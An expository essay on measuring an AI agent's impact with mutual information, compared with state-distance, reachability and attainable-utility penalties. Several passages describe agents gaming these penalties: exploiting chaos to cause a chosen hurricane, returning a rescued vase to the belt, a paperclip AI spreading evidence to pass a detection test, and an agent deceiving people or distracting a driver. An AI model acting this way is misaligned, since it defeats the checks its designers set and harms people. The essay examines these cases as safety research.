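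Choosing large-scale variables doesn't settle which ones matter, either. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument that an AI might realise its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years the planets will be in significantly different places, by an amount it can estimate. Killing every human being would be trivial compared with displacing that much mass. Naiff and Goel conclude that designers cannot define impact without specifying something about what people value. When impact is measured as mutual information, the argument changes slightly. If the AI's action can already be identified from the planets' positions a billion years from now, the penalty is at its maximum, and killing everyone adds nothing to it.

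### Noise along a chain

Distance has an effect similar to coarse-graining, because information about an action reaches distant variables only through the variables in between. Suppose a broken vase puts its owner in a bad mood, the mood affects a phone call, and the call affects a friend's plans for the evening. If the call is the only connection, the friend's plans cannot contain more information about the robot's route than the call does.

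Information can disappear quickly along a noisy chain. For example, one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, passes along a series of links, and each link flips it 10% of the time. After n links, the probability that the bit is wrong is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. The final value provides 0.53 bits of information about the original after one link, 0.08 bits after five and 0.008 after ten. After the first few links, each additional one removes about 36% of the remaining information.

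Now suppose each link holds fifteen copies of the bit. Each copy still flips 10% of the time, but the link then resets all fifteen to the majority value, which is wrong only about once in 30,000 links.

| Links | Bits left with a single copy | Bits left with fifteen copies and correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.9995 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.97 |

The warmth that a robot's motor adds to the air behaves like the single copy. A digital file behaves like the corrected record, since storage systems regularly check and repair it. If V consists of distant variables, the penalty counts the file but not the warm air, and nobody has to list either one.

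### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth turned this pattern into a general result in a forum post, *The Telephone Theorem*. M₀ is the starting variable, here the agent's action, and M₁, M₂ and so on are successive layers around it. Each layer must include everything through which the inside can affect the outside. The layers might be concentric shells of air around a toaster, or snapshots of a sealed box at successive times. If a witness to the robot's accident might write about it twenty years later, the witness's memory belongs to every layer between the accident and the writing.

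By the data-processing inequality, the information about M₀ cannot increase from one layer to the next. Since it also cannot fall below zero, it must approach some limit. Near that limit, each further layer can remove very little of it. After enough layers, the information has therefore either been lost or passes almost perfectly from each layer to the next.

Wentworth then asks what perfect transmission requires. Two neighbouring layers contain exactly the same information about M₀ only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second:

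fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Here fₙ(Mₙ) is the forecast of M₀ that someone would make from layer n. He calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In the whispering game, the length of a message might survive when its content doesn't, because each player repeats roughly the same number of words. In a box of gas, collisions scramble the motion of individual molecules, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which physicists use to describe a gas, stay the same.

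The equality needs to hold only in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old piece, with a small random error in each, and throws the old piece away. They then do the same with each new piece, over and over. No two layers match exactly, but the average length changes less and less as the number of pieces doubles, so information about the original length survives forever. The final average is as accurate a measure of the original length as a single cut.

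For an impact penalty, this suggests that distant variables respond only to effects on things that last. *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023), a critique of Wentworth's research that includes a formal proof of the theorem, illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs never affect the mouse in a way it could predict, but the cat's position and direction do.

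### Objections to the theorem

One commenter on Wentworth's post found the mathematics close to tautological. On this reading, the theorem amounts to two facts. First, to predict M₀ from a later layer, it is enough to keep the prediction of M₀ that the layer supports. Second, the loss of information about M₀ cannot continue forever, so the uncertainty about M₀ eventually stops growing. Neither fact identifies which quantities survive in a real system, and the commenter did not know how to find them in general.

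Chan, Lang and Jenner add that the theorem places no limit on how much information survives. It holds even for a chain that preserves everything, as they note in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to their critique. The complete microscopic state of the world at successive times is such a chain. The theorem therefore cannot fix a penalty that uses the wrong variables. Wentworth's hope that large systems interact through a few summary quantities may be correct in practice, but it needs a separate argument.

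The theorem also describes infinitely long chains, and convergence may be slow. In the worked example above, both chains end at zero bits, because even the corrected record occasionally picks up an error. But the corrected record still has half its information after about 3,700 links, and by then the single copy has been useless for thousands of links. This difference matters to a designer who chooses a V fifty years away, but the limit doesn't show it. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain where the information barely falls. Long chains must have links where little is lost. If an action has 3 bits of entropy and the chain has 1,000 links, at least one link loses no more than 0.003 bits.

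The commenter also objects that the theorem doesn't establish something Wentworth wanted to conclude, that a short summary of a nearby object is enough to predict everything far from it. The theorem fixes M₀ and describes what increasingly distant layers reveal about it. Wentworth's conclusion would require fixing the object and varying the distant thing that someone wants to predict, which the theorem doesn't do. The objection applies less to the mutual information I(A; V), because the agent's action is fixed and the penalty depends on what distant variables reveal about it.

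The theorem also doesn't give designers a way to measure how far away a variable is. Filan said in the interview that the layers could be closely or loosely packed, and Wentworth agreed that the theorem concerns only the limit. In another of Filan's examples, a house has one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another, pointing elsewhere, that broadcasts the heart rates of the people inside. Variables at the same distance from the house would then contain entirely different information about it, depending on their direction.

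### Why distant variables might be the ones that matter

Wentworth told AXRP that people care about impact on large-scale things and not about "rattlings of molecules in the air". One reason he gave for focusing on distance was that most things in a large world are far from any given place, so most possible goals mainly concern distant things. An agent can affect those goals only through information that travels that far. Averaged over a wide range of goals, the effects that matter are therefore mostly effects on the information that reaches distant places. Filan asked whether this was related to attainable utility preservation, which also considers a range of goals, and Wentworth said the two were "pretty directly related".

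This is a good reason to expect a grab for power to show up in distant variables, since power is useful for many distant goals. It is a weaker reason to ignore what happens nearby, because people care a great deal about their own homes, unlike average goal-seekers spread evenly over the universe. If information about the broken vase has to pass through ten links like those in the single-copy chain, the robot's penalty for breaking it is less than 0.008 bits.

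Armstrong and Levinstein say that someone who lived in London in the 19th century, and of whom no record remains, probably had a very low impact. This may be right about the person's effect on the present. But if one unrecorded Londoner murdered another, the murder also had a very low impact by this standard, and an AI whose penalty was measured a century later could commit a similar murder with little or no penalty.

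### Chaos

The effect of an action fades in a noisy chain and grows in a chaotic system, but even when it grows, the information observers can get from it disappears.

Wentworth's standard example is a billiard table. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction, so even a tiny initial error soon makes the balls' positions unpredictable. If an error in position also doubled with each collision, a nanometre would grow to the width of a ball in about 26 collisions. He also describes a system whose state is a single number, and an observer sees ten of its binary digits. With each step, those ten digits come to depend on one more digit of the starting number, so after a hundred steps they depend on more than a hundred digits, most of them far too fine for anyone to have measured.

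The staircase lamp from earlier illustrates how this affects mutual information. Suppose it has a hundred switches instead of two, each set by a separate coin toss, and that flipping any one of them turns the lamp on or off. But the lamp provides 0 bits about a particular switch to someone who can see 98 or fewer of the other 99. Only someone who can see all 99 gets the full bit.

The weather has a similar structure, with air molecules in place of switches. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which might change the weather and delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Despite the enormous consequences, Armstrong and Levinstein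 don't want to call the breakfast high-impact, since any number of trivial things could have swung such an election.

A penalty on actual changes would treat these cases badly. Arbital calls one result "chaotic permissiveness". If the agent's slightest movement will rearrange all the air in the atmosphere anyway, deliberately causing a hurricane in a chosen place adds nothing to the penalty, so the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from putting the air molecules where it wants them.

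### Counting only foreseeable effects

The natural remedy is to compute I(A; V | s) from forecasts that someone could actually make. For example, suppose that a hurricane has a 1% chance of hitting a certain city next September, and that no feasible forecast changes if the agent releases a butterfly. Releasing the butterfly then scores 0 bits, even if it alters the later weather. Now suppose that another agent has a machine with a 90% chance of steering a hurricane into the city. If that agent is equally likely to use the machine or leave it alone, whether a hurricane hits the city provides 0.72 bits of information about the choice.

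Armstrong and Levinstein adopt this approach when they ask what changes one could predict from learning that the AI is on. They add that an AI's limitations can help separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. If an outcome is too chaotic for the AI to predict, its estimates with and without its own involvement will be close together. Naiff and Goel likewise argue that a measure of impact should count only predictable effects, because this is roughly what people mean by avoiding side effects.

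Arbital replies that this may confuse the agent's model of the world with the world itself. Would it be acceptable for the agent to release a poison into the environment as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt?

Whether the measure detects a harm depends on what V contains. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, about two of whom die in an ordinary week. An agent is equally likely to release a poison or not, and the poison would kill 100 people at random. The fate of any particular resident provides only 0.0045 bits about the agent's choice, because that resident will probably survive either way, but the number of deaths in the town provides almost exactly 1 bit. Including totals in V, or the fates of all the residents together, therefore answers the simplest form of the objection, because the measure can then detect the poisoning even if no one knows who the victims will be.

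Other forms are harder to answer. If the poison kills one unknown person, the number of deaths that week provides only about 0.12 bits, because ordinary variation almost hides the extra death. And if the agent has no idea that the chemical is poisonous, its forecasts for the town are the same whether or not it releases the chemical, so by those forecasts the release has zero impact. The robot that thought the vase was rubber had the same problem. A penalty based on the agent's own forecasts gives the lowest scores to the agent that knows least, and discourages it from learning more.

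The forecasts could instead come from a better-informed source, but not one that knows too much. A forecaster with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power could trace the chaotic effects of even the smallest action, and all actions would again score the same. The forecaster needs to know about toxicology but not the position of every molecule in the atmosphere.

Armstrong and Levinstein ran into this limit when they proposed measuring an AI's impact by how easily an ideal reasoner could detect the AI decades later. They acknowledged that an unlimited reasoner with all the data might always succeed. They therefore gave the reasoner unlimited time to think but only a random sample of the data, and they counted the AI as detected once the evidence was likely to favour one answer by more than ten to one.

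### Usable information

A different restriction applies to the thinking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer who can use only certain methods of prediction. Let F be the set of predictors available to the observer, such as all the programs that run fast enough. After seeing the later state v, a predictor f assigns the probability f\[v](a) to each possible action a. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the action the agent really took, so a predictor that said 50% loses 1 bit and one that was certain and correct loses nothing. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best available predictor:

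H_F(A | V) = min over f in F of the average of −log₂ f\[V](A).

The usable information is the amount by which seeing V reduces this loss:

I_F(V → A) = H_F(A) − H_F(A | V).

If F contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require only that the observer can always ignore the evidence, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If the observer already knows the action probabilities, H_F(A) is the entropy of the action, and adding predictors to F never reduces the usable information.

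Xu and colleagues' main example is encryption. Intercepted messages have high mutual information with an enemy's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but to any realistic reader they are noise. Under RSA, a widely used system in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, a text and its encrypted version determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict. The usable information is close to zero for the encrypted version and much higher for the original. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) makes a similar point about machine learning datasets. Encrypting the texts makes the task harder but doesn't change the mutual information between the texts and their labels.

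In chaotic weather, the atmosphere a year later may still contain information about the butterfly, but as with an encrypted message, nobody can extract it, so the usable information is zero. The poison is different because a count of deaths is easy to read. The penalty registers the poison only if F contains a predictor that models the chemical's effects.

Usable information lacks two properties of mutual information that matter for an impact penalty. The first is symmetry. Xu and colleagues point out that modern cryptography assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Suppose an agent encrypts its plan with a public key and publishes the result, and there are too many possible plans for anyone to try them all. Someone who knows the plan can predict the published file exactly, but someone who has only the file can learn almost nothing about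 the plan. Usable information can therefore differ between the two directions, while mutual information is the same in both, so a designer who uses it has to decide whether impact means that the action helps to predict the world or that the world helps to identify the action.

The other property is the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a message creates usable information, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage because it explains why processing data can help people and machines learn. For an impact penalty, though, distance no longer guarantees a lower score. If someone publishes the key ten years after the agent publishes its encrypted plan, the usable information in the file rises from almost zero to the whole plan. A V set at one month would miss this increase, while one set at eleven years would include it.

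Designers also have to choose F. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which discusses machine learning in physics, lists some limits on real systems, including finite numerical precision, memory and training time. Any of these could define the observer for an impact penalty. Designers would want an observer strong enough to recognise a poisoning, but computers and forecasting methods improve, so an effect that counts as unforeseeable today may be easy to predict in a few years.

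In practice, the observer would probably be a trained model, so the choice of training data matters too. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates of usable information usually assume that the cases used to find the best predictor follow the same distribution as the cases used to test it. An agent that does something unprecedented breaks this assumption. A model trained on ordinary weeks in the town would have no mass poisonings in its training data, and it may be unable to interpret the hundred extra deaths.

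## Bits compared with the size of a change: state-distance measures

Suppose an agent is equally likely to release a poison or not, and the poison kills 100 of a town's 10,000 residents. As in the previous section, the week's death count provides almost exactly 1 bit about the agent's choice. If the poison kills everyone, the count still provides 1 bit. Mutual information measures how reliably the agent's choice can be inferred from the later world state, so once the choice is obvious, further harm adds nothing to the score. Most other impact penalties are based on the size of the change instead.

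### Distance from the start and from a baseline

A state-distance penalty needs a description of the world, usually a list of numbers, and a rule for how far apart two descriptions are. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the penalty after every action, so that the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state after the action, bₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment, d is the distance between them, and β is a weight like μ. The baseline and the distance are separate choices, and the team shows that each can cause a different kind of bad behaviour.

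In one of the team's small grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the plate off the belt. With no penalty, it leaves the plate on the belt. A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline makes the agent take the plate and deprive the customer of the meal, because the starting state can't be reached again once the sushi has been eaten.

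In another grid world, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent did nothing, it contains a broken vase. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which brings the world closer to the baseline again.

Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing in just the last step. Each effect then counts once, when the agent causes it. But comparing only these two states would miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too. They therefore simulate both states forward with the agent idle and compare the two futures.

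Lindner and colleagues discuss a case in which this goes wrong. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. In the simulation, the agent does nothing after opening the door, so it immediately receives a penalty for the broken vase. Closing the door saves the vase but does not cancel the penalty.

Choosing the distance takes as much care as choosing the baseline. Naiff and Goel formalise Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of world variables with a distance equal to the largest gap between any variable and its baseline value. Under this distance, a plan that moves one variable by ten units counts the same as a plan that moves a thousand variables by ten units each. Adding up the gaps would distinguish the two plans, but a sum over billions of variables might consist mostly of tiny, meaningless gaps. Arbital considers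 adding up how far every atom ends up from where it would otherwise have been, and notes that this total might drop to zero as soon as the AI decided that the world contained quarks and no atoms.

### A penalty on the final state alone

An ordinary distance penalty also depends on how long a change lasts. Suppose a robot moves a chair 2 metres to get a box past it, carries the box through and puts the chair back. The chair's distance from its baseline position is 2 metres after the first step, 2 after the second and 0 after the third, so the penalty adds up to 4 even though the chair ends up where it started.

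Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, propose *distance-impact penalties*, which make the agent pay for increases in distance and give it back the same amount for decreases. In the form that Naiff and Goel report, the penalty for one step is

γ d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; bₜ).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent reduces the value of each later reward. Writing dₜ for the distance at step t, the discounted total over T steps is

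Σ γᵗ (γ dₜ₊₁ − dₜ) = γᵀ d_T − d₀,

because every distance in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last term, d₀, is zero if the agent starts at the baseline. With γ = 1, the robot with the chair pays 2, then 0, then −2, for a total of 0.

Griffin and colleagues prove that the total depends only on the agent's final impact. In their grid-world tests, the penalties prevented side effects and still let the agent finish its task. The method works with algorithms that learn by trial and error without a model of their surroundings, so it is much easier to use than a method that simulates, after every action, what would happen if the agent did nothing.

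This kind of penalty is suitable for chairs and front doors. But temporary harm goes unpenalized if the description of the world returns to its baseline by the last step. And if the baseline is a world without the agent, the robot that rescued the vase can still cancel its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

### Bits need no metric

Every distance also depends on the units. Suppose a robot can finish its job either by leaving a window open, which cools the room by 5 degrees, or by pushing a chair 1 metre out of place. If the designers add up degrees and metres, the window has a distance of 5 and the chair a distance of 1, so the robot pushes the chair. If they measure the chair's position in centimetres, its distance is 100, so the robot leaves the window open, even though the physical effects of both options are unchanged.

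Mutual information doesn't have this problem, because it contains no distances. Let W be a new name or number for each value of V, with no two values sharing a name. Then

p(w | a) / p(w) = p(v | a) / p(v),

since w occurs exactly when v does. For quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, a change of units stretches the probability density in the numerator and the one in the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The average logarithm of the ratio is the mutual information, so that stays the same too. Nor does it matter whether a description treats the spinning fan from the first section as constant or changing. If the agent cannot affect the fan, either description provides 0 bits about its choice.

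The designers still have to choose the variables. Renaming values preserves information if each old value gets its own new name, but a description that lumps values together may lose some. Mutual information also doesn't measure which of the robot's two options is worse. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the thermometer alone or the chair alone is enough to identify its choice, so each provides 1 bit. The condition of a hospital would also provide 1 bit if the coin toss decided whether the robot burned it down.

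### The button and the note-taker

Amodei and colleagues give two counterexamples to penalising empowerment, the largest mutual information an agent could produce between its actions and later world states. In the first, an agent can press or not press a button that cuts electrical power to a million houses. With only two actions, the agent has at most 1 bit of empowerment, despite the enormous effect. In the second, someone in the room writes down everything the agent does. Each action can be recovered from the notes, so empowerment is at its maximum, although the notes hardly matter. They conclude that empowerment measures precision of control more than total impact.

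The same is true of mutual information when the agent's choices are uncertain. Suppose an agent takes a thousand steps and picks each time from eight equally likely actions. If someone writes them all down, the notes carry 3,000 bits of information about the actions. If the agent instead has a button that blacks out a million homes and presses it with probability one half, the blackout carries one bit. With the same penalty per bit, the agent would be penalized 3,000 times as much for letting someone take notes as for using the button this way.

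I(A; V) cannot exceed the entropy of A or the entropy of V. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which studies teams of language models that pass their work from one to the next, gives an example of the second limit. An early choice may completely change what the later models write. If the researchers record only whether the final answer was right, that record provides at most 1 bit about the choice, and none if the new text leads to the same verdict. The paper therefore also measures the information about the choice in the text of the later responses.

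### Size enters through a logarithm

Mutual information does respond to size when a small effect would be hard to see. Suppose, as another worked example, that an agent controls the gates of a dam, and V is the level of the river at a bridge downstream. Rain and wind move the level by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The agent's choices move it by an amount that also follows a bell curve, independent of the weather. The standard formula for this case is

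I(A; V) = ½ log₂ (1 + signal variance / noise variance).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the signal is the agent's effect and the noise is the weather's.

| Standard deviation of the agent's effect | Mutual information | Average distance from the level without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.5 bits | 0.8 cm |
| 10 cm | 3.3 bits | 8 cm |
| 1,000 cm | 10 bits | 798 cm |

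From the ripple in the top row to the ten-metre flood in the bottom row, the distance grows a thousandfold but the information only twentyfold. Well above the noise, each tenfold increase in distance adds 3.3 bits, so going from a 10-metre flood to a 100-metre one adds the same penalty as going from 10 centimetres to 1 metre, even though most real damage grows at least in proportion to the flood.

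The score depends as much on the noise as on the signal. In a laboratory tank where stray movements of the water have a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, an agent that moves the water by about a centimetre scores 10 bits, the same as the flood.

Undoing the logarithm in this example gives the signal variance divided by the noise variance, 2²ᴵ − 1, which is 1 for the ripple and a million for the flood. But the same formula turns the power button's 1 bit into 3 and the notebook's 3,000 bits into a number with about 1,800 digits, so the notebook scores far above the flood and the power button far below it.

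### Adding up the information in each variable

Another repair would count how many things reveal the agent's choice. The designers divide the later world into variables V₁, V₂ and so on, measure the information in each one separately, and add up the results:

R = Σ I(A; Vᵢ).

If the agent presses the power button half the time, the state of each house's power supply gives 1 bit of information about that choice, and the million houses add up to a million bits. Likewise, breaking a hundred vases scores a hundred times as much as breaking one. The sum therefore grows with the size of the harm, without needing a measure of distance between states.

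Designers no longer have to choose units, but they do have to choose how to divide the world into variables, and the score depends on that choice. If they use the city's total electricity consumption as a single variable, the blackout scores 1 bit. If they count the 50 substations that supply the houses, it scores 50 bits, and if they count 20 light bulbs per house, it scores 20 million. Dividing the land into squares of equal area would make a blackout on a few large farms score more than a blackout in a crowded block of flats.

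The note-taker's score also rises when people copy the notes. If the 3,000 bits go on a website and 10,000 people save a copy, the copies score 30 million bits, thirty times as much as the blackout.

Faint effects cause a similar problem when each variable's bits are counted separately and then added. In the previous section, an AI's choice between two plans shifted each of a billion variables by a tiny fraction of its noise, and all of them together provided about 0.8 bits. If the fraction is a ten-thousandth, the separate amounts add up to 1.8 bits, more than the one bit there is to learn about the choice. With a trillion such variables the sum is about 1,800 bits, so warming some air slightly gets the same score as cutting off 1,800 houses.

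The sum can also be too low. Suppose the agent's choice A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a separate fair coin toss sets a key K to 0 or 1. The later world contains two variables, K and A XOR K, which is 1 if A and K differ and 0 if they match. Each variable alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is, so it provides 0 bits about A. Together they determine A exactly, so they provide 1 bit, but the sum of the separate amounts is 0.

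One identity covers both errors. Let C(V) = Σ H(Vᵢ) − H(V), the number of bits by which the variables overlap with one another, and let C(V | A) be the same overlap for someone who already knows the action. Then

Σ I(A; Vᵢ) − I(A; V) = C(V) − C(V | A).

In the blackout, if you know whether one house has power, you know whether they all do, so C(V) is 999,999 bits. Once you know whether the agent pressed the button, looking at one house tells you nothing more about the others, so C(V | A) is 0 and the sum is 999,999 bits too high. With the key, the two variables are independent, but if you know A, you can work out either one from the other. C(V) is therefore 0 and C(V | A) is 1 bit, so the sum is 1 bit too low.

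Adding up the information in every pair of variables would detect the key, but not a choice that takes three variables to reconstruct. Even checking pairs would take a lot of computation, since a million houses have about 500 billion pairs.

### How much of the future one must sample

Armstrong's early work on reduced impact also measures how widely an AI's traces have spread, without adding up bits. *Reduced impact AI* starts from a case like the forgotten Londoner in the previous section. If investigators fifty years later can find no evidence for or against someone's existence, that person had a reduced impact. But nearly everything leaves some evidence.

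*Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes a refinement that Armstrong worked out with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two computers stand in similar shielded rooms. One runs an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and the other runs a harmless program that calculates digits of *e* and is soon deleted. A random process may stop either program from starting. Fifty years later, a hypothetical superintelligence tries to determine whether a given program ran. It samples data about the universe at random until the data are 90 times more likely under one answer than under the other. The paperclip AI counts as having a reduced impact if the superintelligence would expect to need as much data for the AI as for the harmless program.

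A few samples would be enough to detect an AI that had covered planets with paperclip factories. Armstrong used a ratio of likelihoods because nobody can be sure that the two programs are exactly equally likely to start. The ratio doesn't depend on that chance, whereas mutual information about whether an AI is on does, as an earlier section explained.

Armstrong and Levinstein dropped the comparison with the harmless program and kept only the ten-to-one test described earlier. Their R is the smallest share ρ of the data that would pass this test. Since ρ falls as impact rises, a penalty could use 1/ρ.

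The measure ranks the blackout and the notebook correctly in a simplified example. The example assumes that a single record of the AI's activity is enough to show that the AI was active, and that the AI counts as detected when a random sample has a 50% chance of containing such a record.

| Traces of the AI in the data | Share of the data needed |
|---|---|
| One notebook | 50% |
| 100 copies of the notebook | 0.7% |
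| A million houses without power | 0.00007% |
| A coded record and its key, stored separately | 71% |

If the superintelligence samples data from the night of the blackout, a penalty of 1/ρ gives the notebook a score of 2 and the blackout about 1.4 million. Data from fifty years later might contain hardly a trace of either. The split record is harder to detect than the plain one, since the sample needs both halves, but not impossible, as it was with the sum. Adding irrelevant data makes no difference, because every record still has the same chance of being in the sample. Splitting each house's record into records for 20 light bulbs divides ρ by about 20, so the measure still depends on what counts as one thing.

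The printed formula has a further weakness: it averages the ratio of probabilities, so a rare observation with a very large ratio can dominate the result. Suppose the notebook is a million times more likely to exist if the AI was on. A sample of one ten-thousandth of the data will almost certainly miss the notebook, yet the average ratio is about 100, well above the threshold of ten. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would avoid this, because finding the notebook gives 20 bits but happens only once in ten thousand samples, which adds 0.002 bits to the average. The average logarithm is the divergence between the two distributions of data, so the measure would again be in bits.

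Armstrong also found a loophole in his comparison. The paperclip AI could find out whether the harmless program had run, then spread that information across the universe along with its paperclips. Evidence about both programs would then be equally easy to find, so the AI would pass the test. He suggested counting only evidence about the harmless program that was not also evidence about the AI, and said the point needed more thought.

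### What can still be achieved

Counting traces does not distinguish a dark house from a photograph of one. Another way to measure the size of a change is to check which states or goals are still reachable after the agent has acted.

The simplest version measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

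where N is the number of steps that the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. If the agent can never reach y, the value is 0. With the penalty 1 − R(s; b), an agent that breaks one vase has made the baseline unreachable and pays the maximum of 1, and it pays nothing more for breaking another 99. This is the same defect as the power button's single bit. The penalty failed on the box-pushing grid world too, whichever baseline the team used. The agent can never get the box out of the corner. It can move the box back after the harmless push, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it still cannot restore the original arrangement. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty.

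*Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all the states in the set S:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. Pushing the box into the corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the penalty is larger than for pushing the box aside.

The measure is not quite proportional to the damage, though. Suppose a room has ten vases, nobody can mend a broken one, and the agent has unlimited time (γ = 1). There are 1,024 arrangements of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, for a score of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the score to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999, so each vase adds less than the one before. The logarithm of the number of arrangements the agent can still reach works better here because it falls by exactly 1 bit per broken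 vase. When every action has a definite result, that logarithm is empowerment, so a penalty on *lost* empowerment would grow in proportion to the number of vases broken.

*Attainable utility* replaces the list of states with a list of goals. For each reward function r in a chosen set, it compares the most reward the agent could collect from the present state with the most it could collect from the baseline:

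d(s; b) = (1/number of goals) Σ |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|.

Here V_r is the best achievable total for goal r. Because of the absolute value, gaining abilities is penalized as much as losing them, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with a simple learning agent. When the baseline was doing nothing for one step, the agent avoided taking the sushi, putting the vase back on the belt or pushing the box into the corner under either measure.

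If the goals include heating homes and keeping hospital machines running, a permanent blackout receives a high score and a change to a notebook receives almost none. But if pressing the button again restores the power, the agent can still achieve nearly everything it could before, so the blackout receives a low score for as long as it lasts.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the doctoral thesis of Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, shows that this measure is also a distance. Averaging the difference in value over a suitable distribution of reward functions gives a proper metric on states. A designer who picks a set of reward functions at random is estimating that metric from a sample. The metric compares what the agent could do in each room, so designers no longer need a common unit for the moved chair and the cooler room, but they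 do have to choose the distribution of reward functions.

Turner had earlier argued against measuring differences between states of the world, at least as a starting point. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, posted under the name TurnTrout (2019), Turner recalls proposing that impact was about changes in the identities of objects, then spending three minutes listing counterexamples. These included losing one's keys, being locked in a room, failing a crucial exam and going blind, all of which are serious for the person involved but barely change the objects in the world. Turner concedes that something must be physically different for an event to matter, but adds that not every difference matters. Turner therefore recommends asking why people *think* an event is a big deal, and answers that it changes how well they can achieve their goals.

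This is a strong objection to bits as well as to distances. Someone can learn where the keys went equally well whether the agent hung them on a different hook or dropped them down a drain, so both actions score the same in bits. Attainable utility separates them because the owner can still get into the house if the keys are on a hook.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which Turner co-wrote, also points out that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. It can also give two states the same score at every horizon when one offers far more control. Suppose one agent must choose between two rooms and the door locks behind it, while another can walk back and forth between two rooms. After any number of steps, each agent could be in either of two places, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. But over ten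 steps the second agent could have followed 1,024 different paths, and the first only two. The paper accepts that measuring information about whole paths might fix this. It instead uses a measure based on the best achievable reward, because reinforcement learning already describes an agent's goals in terms of reward.

Even a good measure of a change's size doesn't distinguish harm from help. Lindner and colleagues argue that current measures need some notion of value, since an agent's effects can be neutral or positive and a designer cares much more about a hurricane than about a change in the breeze. In an interview for AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna suggested that designers could learn the low-impact part of a reward function from information about human preferences, and that keeping this part separate would make the reward function easier to interpret. Naiff and Goel think learning this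 part may be easier than learning everything people value. For example, they say Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a high-impact act, but disagreed about whether to do it. Where people disagree about impact, designers could use the highest estimate.

Wentworth raised a further difficulty with attainable utility in a comment on Turner's post: if the goals are those of real people, their beliefs can be wrong. Some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. An agent that preserved people's ability to reach what they *expect* to be a good outcome could do so by deceiving them, and it is unclear what it would mean to preserve their real ability to make ghosts happy. Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which an agent might distract a driver who was about to notice a cliff ahead, because noticing it would lower the driver's estimate of what was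 still achievable. Turner didn't think the formula was ready to use as an explicit objective, and described the practical method as a way to stop an agent from catastrophically disempowering people, whatever its intentions towards them.

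## Correlation compared with influence: causal measures

An impact penalty should apply only to changes the agent causes, but mutual information measures correlation. It can be high for an agent that affects nothing and zero for an agent with a strong effect. Two worked examples show these errors.

### Umbrellas and heating

Suppose an agent at a café puts out umbrellas whenever rain is forecast. It rains on half of all days, and the forecast is right 90% of the time. Learning whether it rained reduces the uncertainty about the umbrellas from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the umbrellas and the rain share 0.53 bits of mutual information. With a penalty of 5 points per bit, the agent would lose about 2.7 points a day, even though the umbrellas have no effect on the rain. It could avoid the penalty by ignoring the forecast.

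The penalty I(A; V | s) avoids this error if s, the known present state, includes the forecast. Anyone who has read the forecast already knows whether the umbrellas will be out, so they learn nothing more about the umbrellas from the rain. But the designers have to know everything the agent responds to and record all of it in s. If the agent reads a forecast that they left out, the penalty again includes the 0.53 bits.

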